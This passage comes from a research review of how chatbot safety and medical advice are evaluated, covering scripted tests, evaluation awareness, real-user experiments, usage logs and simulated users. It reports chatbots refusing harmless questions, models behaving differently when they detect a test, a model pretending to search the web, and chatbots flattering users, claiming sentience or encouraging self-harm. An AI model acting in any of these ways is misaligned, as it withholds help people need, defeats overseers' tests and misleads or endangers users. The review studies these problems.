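Only one of the support workers lowered their own expectations when the signs were spread out, and only for a single scenario. The researchers scored only the reply to the last message, so a model that had told the user to see a doctor earlier got no credit for it. This could account for some of the gap.

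Both versions had the same number of messages, so the table shows the effect of spreading out the signs, not of length. Peart and colleagues cite evidence on length from a study that inserted suicidal statements into real therapy transcripts and found that models flagged them less reliably the later they appeared. They also note that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations. The decline can be steep under hostile pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models with a simulated user who pursued a harmful request for about 50 turns. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% to 15–44%.

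Performance doesn't always decline in longer conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system for mental health conversations. The system did not perform significantly worse over 11 to 18 turns than in shorter conversations. Eighteen turns is still short, though, and a difference can be real without reaching statistical significance.

A fixed script can be long, and the one by Peart and colleagues exposed a failure that a single message would have missed. But most scripted tests use only one or a few messages, so they probably make chatbots look safer than they are for people who reveal their troubles gradually.

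### The product around the model

The language model is only one part of the product people use. Companies usually add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They may also add filters for dangerous content and a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers often bypass these additions. Peart and colleagues, for example, used a programming interface, sent no system prompt and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

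A chatbot can respond very differently to the same question through its programming interface and on its public website. Cantor and colleagues asked Claude one very-high-risk question about firearms 100 times through each. Claude answered every time through the interface and never on the website. Gemini gave direct answers slightly more often on its website (76.7% of all replies) than through the interface (71.0%), so tests through the interface don't always exaggerate the danger to ordinary users. No standard correction would convert one result into the other.

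Testing on the public website solves part of the problem, and Gu and colleagues did this too. Both teams switched off memory and personalisation where they could, so that one run would not influence the next. But many real users have these features, and a test without them cannot show how they change the chatbot's replies. A chatbot with memory might recall that a user attempted suicide last year and take a vague remark more seriously. It might also have learned over months of conversation that the user dislikes being told to see a doctor.

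Outsiders often can't tell which part of a product produced a reply. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their chat products, but Meta and OpenAI had not when Cantor and colleagues wrote their paper. Companies also update their websites without notice, so a result may be out of date before it appears in a journal.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Human participants know they are in an experiment, and this affects what they do. In 1962, Martin Orne described people who added up numbers on sheet after sheet, tearing each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. He had wanted a task so pointless that they would soon refuse, but they carried on for hours, and many assumed it was some kind of endurance test. Orne called the hints that participants pick up about an experiment "demand characteristics".

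Language models can pick up such cues as well. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers have to measure awareness and behaviour change separately.

Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Much of this ability depended on format. When the researchers used prompts that paired each format (benchmark or casual) with each purpose (testing or real use), the best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 dropped to about 0.5. Those two had labelled almost anything laid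 out like a benchmark question as a test.

The writing style of a prompt can also affect whether a model says it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) placed programming questions next to paragraphs written either like an AI researcher or like an ordinary user. The researcher's style made models more likely to say that they were being tested, by 13 to 27 percentage points. Telling the models that they were talking to real users did not stop them from saying this. But the "researcher" paragraphs were full of technical terms and citations, unlike a scripted message from a distressed teenager. A script polished by therapists might still sound unlike a real user, but this experiment can't show whether a model would notice.

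Simulated conversations can be realistic enough that models struggle to tell them from real ones. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, compared simulated coding sessions with records of staff using a coding assistant at the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the tasks were ordinary, the best model identified the simulation in only 62% of pairs, and most models did worse than chance. The models did better when the simulated task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, which is rare in real use. Real users send suicidal messages often enough that the topic alone shouldn't reveal a test. Peart and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. However, a user who never answers the model's questions might reveal that the conversation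 is a test.

Researchers can't tell whether a chatbot recognizes a test just by checking whether it mentions one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that partly separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no hint of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would. The test prompts came from standard benchmarks and the real ones from chat records, so these signals may also reflect format. Other models mention the possibility of a test more often. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and in 36.3% with it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model talked about being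 tested so often.

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests without an introduction, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. Because compliance was lowest in the last case, the drop under grading does not clearly show that models behave better for an examiner. For most combinations of model and introduction, the change was not statistically significant. These prompts also state outright what kind of situation the model is in, and a model that merely suspects a test may react differently.

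Baek and colleagues argue that a model may try to give AI researchers the result they seem to be looking for, a motive similar to the one Orne described in human subjects. Models trained to be more eager to please became more sensitive to signs of a test. If this is right, a chatbot that recognises a safety test might behave worse than usual, because researchers would find a failure more interesting. Baek and colleagues also found that current methods can't separate this motive from deliberate deception.

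None of these teams tested scripted conversations about mental health. Models can detect some tests, and a statement about the situation can change how some models behave. It is unclear whether this distorts the results of crisis scripts, and in which direction. Researchers could learn more by sending the same script in both polished and careless, everyday language and comparing the replies.

### What identical messages make possible

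Researchers accept these drawbacks because free conversations are hard to compare. If two people each talk to a different chatbot and one conversation goes badly, the reason may be the person rather than the chatbot.

Scripted messages can be sent many times, as they were in a 2025 study by Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues. The team wrote the 30 questions that Cantor and colleagues later reused, and had the clinicians rate on a five-point scale how likely an answer was to help someone end their life. 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that in October 2024 the team sent each question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Elbarbary and colleagues call the resulting 9,000 replies the most methodologically robust evidence in their review.

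The chatbots mostly agreed with the clinicians at the extremes. All three refused every very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk one. They agreed less at the levels in between. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions slightly more often than low-risk ones, 78% against 73%. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that Claude answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. Gemini declined even to name the state with the highest suicide rate. All three chatbots received the same words, so differences between users can't explain these results, and with 100 runs per question, chance is an unlikely explanation too.

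Other researchers can also repeat a scripted test years later. Cantor and colleagues, a team that included McBain, put the questions to newer models and kept the earlier definition of a direct answer. In 2024, the three chatbots had refused all the very-high-risk questions. In 2026, through the programming interface, ChatGPT answered them in one of 600 runs, Gemini in 95 and Claude in 289. All of these answers came from three of the six questions. Records of ordinary conversations could hardly have shown this change as clearly, because people would have asked different things in the two years.

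Scripts also make controlled experiments possible. Peart and colleagues could change where five signs of distress appeared in a conversation while keeping everything else the user said the same. Real users who mentioned a problem early would have received different replies and then written different messages. Researchers can also use a script to ask a chatbot the same question 100 times and see how often it fails, which they could not ask people in a suicidal crisis to do.

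This defence is strongest for single messages. In a longer script, only the user's half of the conversation is identical. Each chatbot also builds on its own earlier replies, so the line about the sister follows a question about suicide in one transcript and advice about bedtimes in another. The two chatbots are then responding to different situations.

A good comparison can also measure something narrow. McBain's team recorded whether a chatbot answered a question directly, which is a rough guide to safety. Cantor and colleagues point out that a direct answer is appropriate when someone asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, and that a refusal may do harm.

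Even a simple ranking of chatbots by safety is useful only if the order is the same in real use, and that order can reverse when researchers access the models differently. Through the programming interface, Claude answered the very-high-risk questions about three times as often as Gemini. On the public websites, Gemini answered them in 86 of 600 runs and Claude in none.

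## What changes when real people do the talking

Researchers can find out what a script leaves out by giving a chatbot the same case twice, once as a complete written description and once through people who describe it in their own words. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with three chatbots and 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. When given the full description, the chatbots almost always named a relevant illness. People who consulted the same chatbots named one about a third of the time, less often than people who mostly used a search engine.

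### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and anaemia, and revised each one until they agreed on what the patient should do. The options were to stay at home, book a routine appointment, get an urgent one, go to a hospital emergency department, or call an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. In one scenario, the reader is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Each scenario also included details about the person's life that were irrelevant to the illness, because real patients have to work out what is relevant too.

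The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it replies) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. The others had to send the chatbot at least one message, but they chose their own words and stopped when they liked. Everyone then picked a course of action and named all the conditions they had considered. Most people did two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

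A response counted as correct if at least one condition in it was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave each chatbot the whole scenario and the same questions directly, 60 times per scenario. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Chatbot | Chatbot given the whole scenario | Chatbot in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
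| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it was given the written scenario. Users then named one in their answers at least 31 points less often than GPT-4o had in the conversations. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, users repeated a relevant condition in at most 53% of the conversations in which GPT-4o had mentioned one.

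Part of the second loss may come from the difference in list length. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, while users named only 1.33, and a longer list is more likely to include a correct condition. But users were also bad at choosing. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

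The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as in the three chatbot groups combined. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, 43.0% of these choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The chatbots could offer less help with this choice than with naming conditions, since even when given the whole scenario, GPT-4o chose correctly in only 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%.

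The script in the therapist study avoids both losses because it supplies the facts and nobody has to act on the replies. A panel reading the transcripts can judge the advice but not whether a user would pick out the useful part.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts the chatbot needed, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of these. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones.

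The chatbots made mistakes of their own. Two of them based their replies on a minor detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two conversations, the chatbot first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

Users also behaved in ways a scriptwriter might not think of. Several asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else. One seems to have held back symptoms on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against them afterwards. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, steered the conversation back, and reached the right conclusion, whereas a fixed script would have recorded only the mistake.

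In the most striking example, two people asked GPT-4o about the headache scenario, in which the cause was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent replies to very similar messages. But only the person who got the correct advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. That detail may explain the different replies, but so could chance, since each conversation happened only once. Either way, the chatbot that gave the dangerous reply could have asked how the headache started.

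### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

The experiment also tested whether cheaper methods would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers picked the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios and compared each chatbot's score on them with the performance of the people who had used it.

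Three chatbots, ten scenarios and two outcomes gave 60 comparisons, and the exam score was higher than people's results in 56 of them. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results. This is a separate problem, because a test that is too easy can still rank cases correctly. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Some of the exam scores are imprecise because only six questions dealt with tinnitus and ten with the haemorrhage.

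The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They told GPT-4o to play someone without medical knowledge, consult one of the three chatbots about a scenario, and answer the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, 300 in total. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They did much better than the human participants on the first task and clearly better on the second.

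To see whether the simulation at least identified the harder scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot, relating people's accuracy in each scenario to the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation went with a ten-point difference among people, while a slope of 0 would mean that simulated accuracy did not help predict people's accuracy.

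| Chatbot | Slope for choosing what to do | Slope for naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. The slope of 0.33 in the first column therefore means that people did about 33 percentage points better in scenarios that every simulated patient got right than in those that every one got wrong. This makes the simulation a little more useful than the slope suggests, although the true difference could be as small as 8 points. The simulation did not predict how well people named conditions, but each line is based on only ten scenarios, so the margins of error allow for a modest relationship in either direction.

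The simulated patients' lack of variation is a problem in itself. Real people described the same case in different ways and reached different conclusions, while ten simulated patients mostly behaved alike.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Participants in the Oxford experiment received £2.25 each to imagine they were ill, using a description of their symptoms. Bean and colleagues chose this design to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the stress of a real emergency. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone who has gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to get the answer right, but may be frightened, embarrassed or in too much pain to type much.

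The chatbots are also old, since the researchers collected the conversations between August and October 2024. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, the project's lead medical practitioner, who said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The experiment supports this for the three models it tested, but it compared them with search engines rather than physicians and provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

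Newer models do well on written questions. Of the three models tested in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems and was the most consistent when asked the same questions again. All three still made major safety errors, especially in acute cases. The researchers conclude that these results do not show that patients can safely use the models unsupervised.

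The format of a written test can matter as well. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) challenged a report that ChatGPT Health had rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. They objected that the test had forced the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and had stopped it from asking questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both as exam questions and as messages in the style of a patient. Using both formats tests a chatbot better than the exam format alone, but the patient-style messages are still scripted, so they can't show what real patients would leave out.

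*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls what such tests skip the "preformulation gap". In a medical interview, the doctor turns a patient's story into an orderly case, but most tests start with the orderly case. The paper proposes checking whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency when facts are missing, and leaves notes a clinician could use. All four can be checked without a patient, but they cover only the chatbot's side of the exchange. Even if a chatbot did all four, users could still go wrong at the second step, when they decide which advice to follow.

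Trained users can benefit a great deal. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial with 68 medical students, nearly all of whom had used language models before. They chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a model's help and 32.4% without it. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. But the students worked from written cases and knew enough medicine to judge the model's suggestions, so neither of the Oxford losses would have affected them much. Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

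These later results show that models have improved and that some users benefit from them, but not whether the gap has narrowed for the general public, because none repeats the Oxford comparison with untrained people and current chatbots. Adam Mahdi, who led the Oxford team, wants such tests to become routine before release, as clinical trials are for medicines.

### Weeks of use instead of one conversation

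A single session can't show how a chatbot affects people who use it every day. In a field trial, participants use a chatbot in their normal lives while researchers control some of the conditions and measure the effects separately. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week field trial run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

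Each participant got a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). The set topics changed daily, and one was "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." The researchers therefore supplied the opening of the required conversation for two-thirds of the participants, who continued it themselves. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

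On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month more dependent on it and lonelier, even after allowing for how lonely they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more.

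The random assignment gives firmer evidence about voice and text. Among people with equal daily use, those assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, though these advantages faded with heavy use. But the engaging voice made people talk longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text, so comparing people with equal use undoes part of the randomisation. Someone who spends six minutes a day with a text chatbot may be a different sort of person from someone who spends six minutes with a voice chatbot.

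Field trials still don't fully reproduce ordinary use. In one month-long trial, 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished and received $100. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required minimum. Most participants apparently did what the researchers paid them to do, while clinicians worry about users who can't stop.

### Records of ordinary use

Chatbot companies hold records of conversations that nobody arranged for a study. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study to the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, only a language model read them. It answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or whether the user was seeking support, and the researchers saw only the answers.

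One study focused on spoken conversations and compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on some day. For most of the about 6,000 heavy users, most of the emotional signs each appeared in under 1% of conversations. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average across users or a test built around a typical user would hide this small group.

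The team also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more signs of emotion in their conversations, which suggests that the automatic labels measured something real. Over three months, most heavy users changed little, but a small number became steadily more emotional. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life had caused this.

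Donated transcripts, which users hand over to researchers themselves, cover far fewer people than company records but reveal much more about each one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred a few. The records contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had no more than 14 messages, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been very long.

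The researchers read samples of the records and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. They had Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message and checked 560 of its decisions by hand. It agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement was .566, where 1 is perfect, and the human raters scored .613 among themselves on a similar measure. Agreement was much worse for some codes. It was only .08 for whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, so counts for that code mean very little.

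By this coding, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. One user became convinced that an AI company was committing genocide against sentient machines. Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. No one writing a five-message script would arrive at such situations, because they developed over thousands of messages between user and chatbot.

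The records also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of these cases, and in 9.9% it encouraged self-harm or made it easier. It responded worse to 82 messages about violence against others, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often it encouraged the violence, 17% in one place and 33.3% in others. Two researchers confirmed each of these messages by hand, but they reviewed only messages that Gemini had flagged, so the count leaves out any hints of suicide that Gemini missed.

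These figures describe 19 people and can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. All 19 reached the researchers because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out records that showed no delusions. The 391,562 messages also can't be treated as independent observations, since each person contributed about 20,000 on average. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The study is strongest as evidence of what can happen, and it gives test writers real situations to start from.

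### What the records leave out

A transcript doesn't show what happens after the user stops typing. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, and someone with only the transcripts might have called that a success. The researchers found that participants' final answers were poor because they asked for them separately. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or treatment records. One of their participants died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, but a transcript usually doesn't show why the user stopped writing.

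*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 completed sessions in 2025 on Symptomate, a free website that assesses symptoms through either a questionnaire or a chatbot. The records include each person's symptoms, the advice they received, and whether they said they planned to seek care. Unlike the participants in the Oxford experiment, these people had their own reasons for using the site. But people who plan to see a doctor may not go, and the records don't show who was actually ill.

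Collections of real conversations can also miss some people entirely. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that people are unlikely to have shared their most sensitive conversations on these terms. About two-thirds of the conversations in the paper's sample had no more than two messages from the user. Company records have gaps too, because users can refuse to let the company use their data or choose a temporary chat, which it doesn't keep for such use. Someone about to confess to suicidal thoughts has more reason than most to do either. Both kinds of data contain almost nothing from people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, and nothing from those who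 never dared to ask.

A record of a conversation can't show how it would have continued after a different reply. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both written such messages and stayed longer. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies at random, as Fang and colleagues did with a chatbot's voice, and that would be hard to justify with people in the middle of a delusion.

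### Why a replayed conversation becomes a script

Real conversations are appealing material for testing a new model because users wrote every message for their own reasons. The simplest method is to send the user's recorded messages to the new model one after another, but after the first message this is a fixed script, because the later messages were replies to a different chatbot. Suppose a user complained of a headache, the chatbot asked how long it had lasted, and the user wrote "Since Tuesday". If the new model instead asks whether the headache came on suddenly, it still gets "Since Tuesday", which the user wrote in answer to a different question.

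A short formula shows where the problem comes from. Write *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on for the user's messages, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the chatbot's replies, and *h*ₖ for everything up to and including the user's message *u*ₖ. The probability that a conversation reaches a particular history *h*ₜ is then

P(*h*ₜ) = P(*u*₁) × the product, for *k* from 1 to *t* − 1, of π(*a*ₖ | *h*ₖ) × U(*u*ₖ₊₁ | *h*ₖ, *a*ₖ)

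Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives a certain reply, and U is the probability that the user responds to it with a certain message. A new model changes π at every turn, so it changes which conversation histories occur. Only the user's opening message is unaffected. If the new model makes the same move as the old one 80% of the time, 0.8⁹, or 13%, of conversations will still match the recorded conversation by the user's tenth message.

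*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes the same problem in training. Training on stored conversations uses histories that another model produced and "ignores how π influences future histories", where π is the model being trained. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raised the problem earlier for systems that book hotels and taxis. It criticises a standard success score for relying on "pseudo-dialogues" whose parts may not fit together.

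Developers can limit this problem by regenerating only one reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. The earlier messages are unchanged, so the user's last message always fits the conversation before it. They used the replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release, and checked the predictions against real use.

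The method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replayed conversations also gave the new model little reason to suspect a test. A detector classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of ordinary test material.

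Using an older model's conversation histories distorted these predictions less than the formula might suggest. The researchers compared replies to the older model's conversations with replies to the new model's own, and estimated that the difference in histories alone would have put no prediction off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Technical differences between the test system and the real product had a larger effect. But the two models were closely related and came from the same company, and a model that asked many more questions than its predecessor would produce histories much less like the old ones. The method also estimates only how often single replies go wrong, without predicting how a conversation would develop. Williams and colleagues call it a "single-turn approximation" that may miss how users and models adapt to each other, although early attempts to simulate further turns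 didn't noticeably improve their predictions.

Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Sheahan and Carroll regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations and predicted real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. Those conversations were short, which probably helped, because a new model would have changed little in a history of one or two messages. After months of nightly conversations with a chatbot, almost the whole history depends on its earlier replies.

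Anthropic deliberately has newer Claude models continue conversations that older ones began. In one test, it used real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that users had shared through a feedback button. The newer model treats the older model's replies, some of them poor, as its own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic states that the test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well in a new conversation. In a similar test on flattery, with a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 changed course in only 10% of cases.

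Someone has to play the user to find out what the user would have written next. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) treats live conversation with people as the direct way to measure a system. A simulated user can take their place, but each error in the imitation affects later messages, and the errors add up over the conversation.

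## Simulated users as a substitute for people

A language model that simulates a user can continue a conversation after a reply that no real user has received, and it lets researchers run thousands of conversations without exposing anyone to bad advice. But simulated users have mostly been politer, more forthcoming and easier to satisfy than people, so a chatbot that does well with them may do worse with real users.

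### How a simulated user works

Before the conversation, researchers write a description of the user for the model. It usually contains a persona (who the user is), a goal, facts the chatbot doesn't know, rules for disclosing them, and a stopping rule. At each turn, the model receives this description and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message.

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Kira, a 29-year-old who has lost her job as a paralegal, lies awake for hours, and sometimes thinks about ending her life. A few added sentences make her willing to talk about herself and open to suggestions, but critical of chatbots.

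Disclosure rules can be much more detailed. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors in online consultations, the simulated patient first answers the doctor's questions. It may then raise the next item on a list if the conversation has reached the right point, with at most one new topic per turn. It ends the consultation when no items or questions are left. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds a trait that makes the simulated patient describe symptoms vaguely, as real patients often do.

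This design solves the worst problem with a fixed script, which is that the chatbot's questions get no answer. For example, a simulated user's private facts might include a plan for suicide. If the chatbot asks about a plan, the simulated user can disclose it and the researchers can see how the chatbot responds, but if the chatbot never asks, the plan may not come up.

Someone still has to write the simulated user, and the rule for when that user discloses information can decide the result. If the user admits to a plan only when asked directly, a chatbot that asks gently will fail, whereas almost every chatbot will pass if the user admits to it at the first kind word. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) therefore calls a patient simulator "part of the measurement instrument".

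### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Two teams tested simulated users on τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. The chatbot can look up and change orders, and the test automatically checks whether it did what the task required, mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. A language model normally plays the customer. Both teams had people play the customer in the same tasks and compared the results.

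Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States for 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once. Each participant read the customer's situation, wrote to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, then filled in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer. The table compares people with one of these models, GPT-4o.

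| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the chatbot asked for a name and postcode, the human participant wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

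To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores. Four compare how people and simulators write and react. For each habit, they divide twice the smaller value by the sum of both, so the politeness figures above give 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or 48%. The other two scores compare the chatbot's success rates and the users' survey ratings. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

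The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with four models that their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of these models, UserLM, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

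The researchers tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like a person by telling it, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Better instructions might still work, but changing one habit can make others worse.

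Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about real customers. The human participants, like the simulators, were playing a role, and someone whose own money is at stake might be ruder or more persistent. The automatic check is a poor measure of satisfaction, since participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. The comparison between people and simulators is still fair, because the same check applied to both.

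### Inflated scores and underestimates

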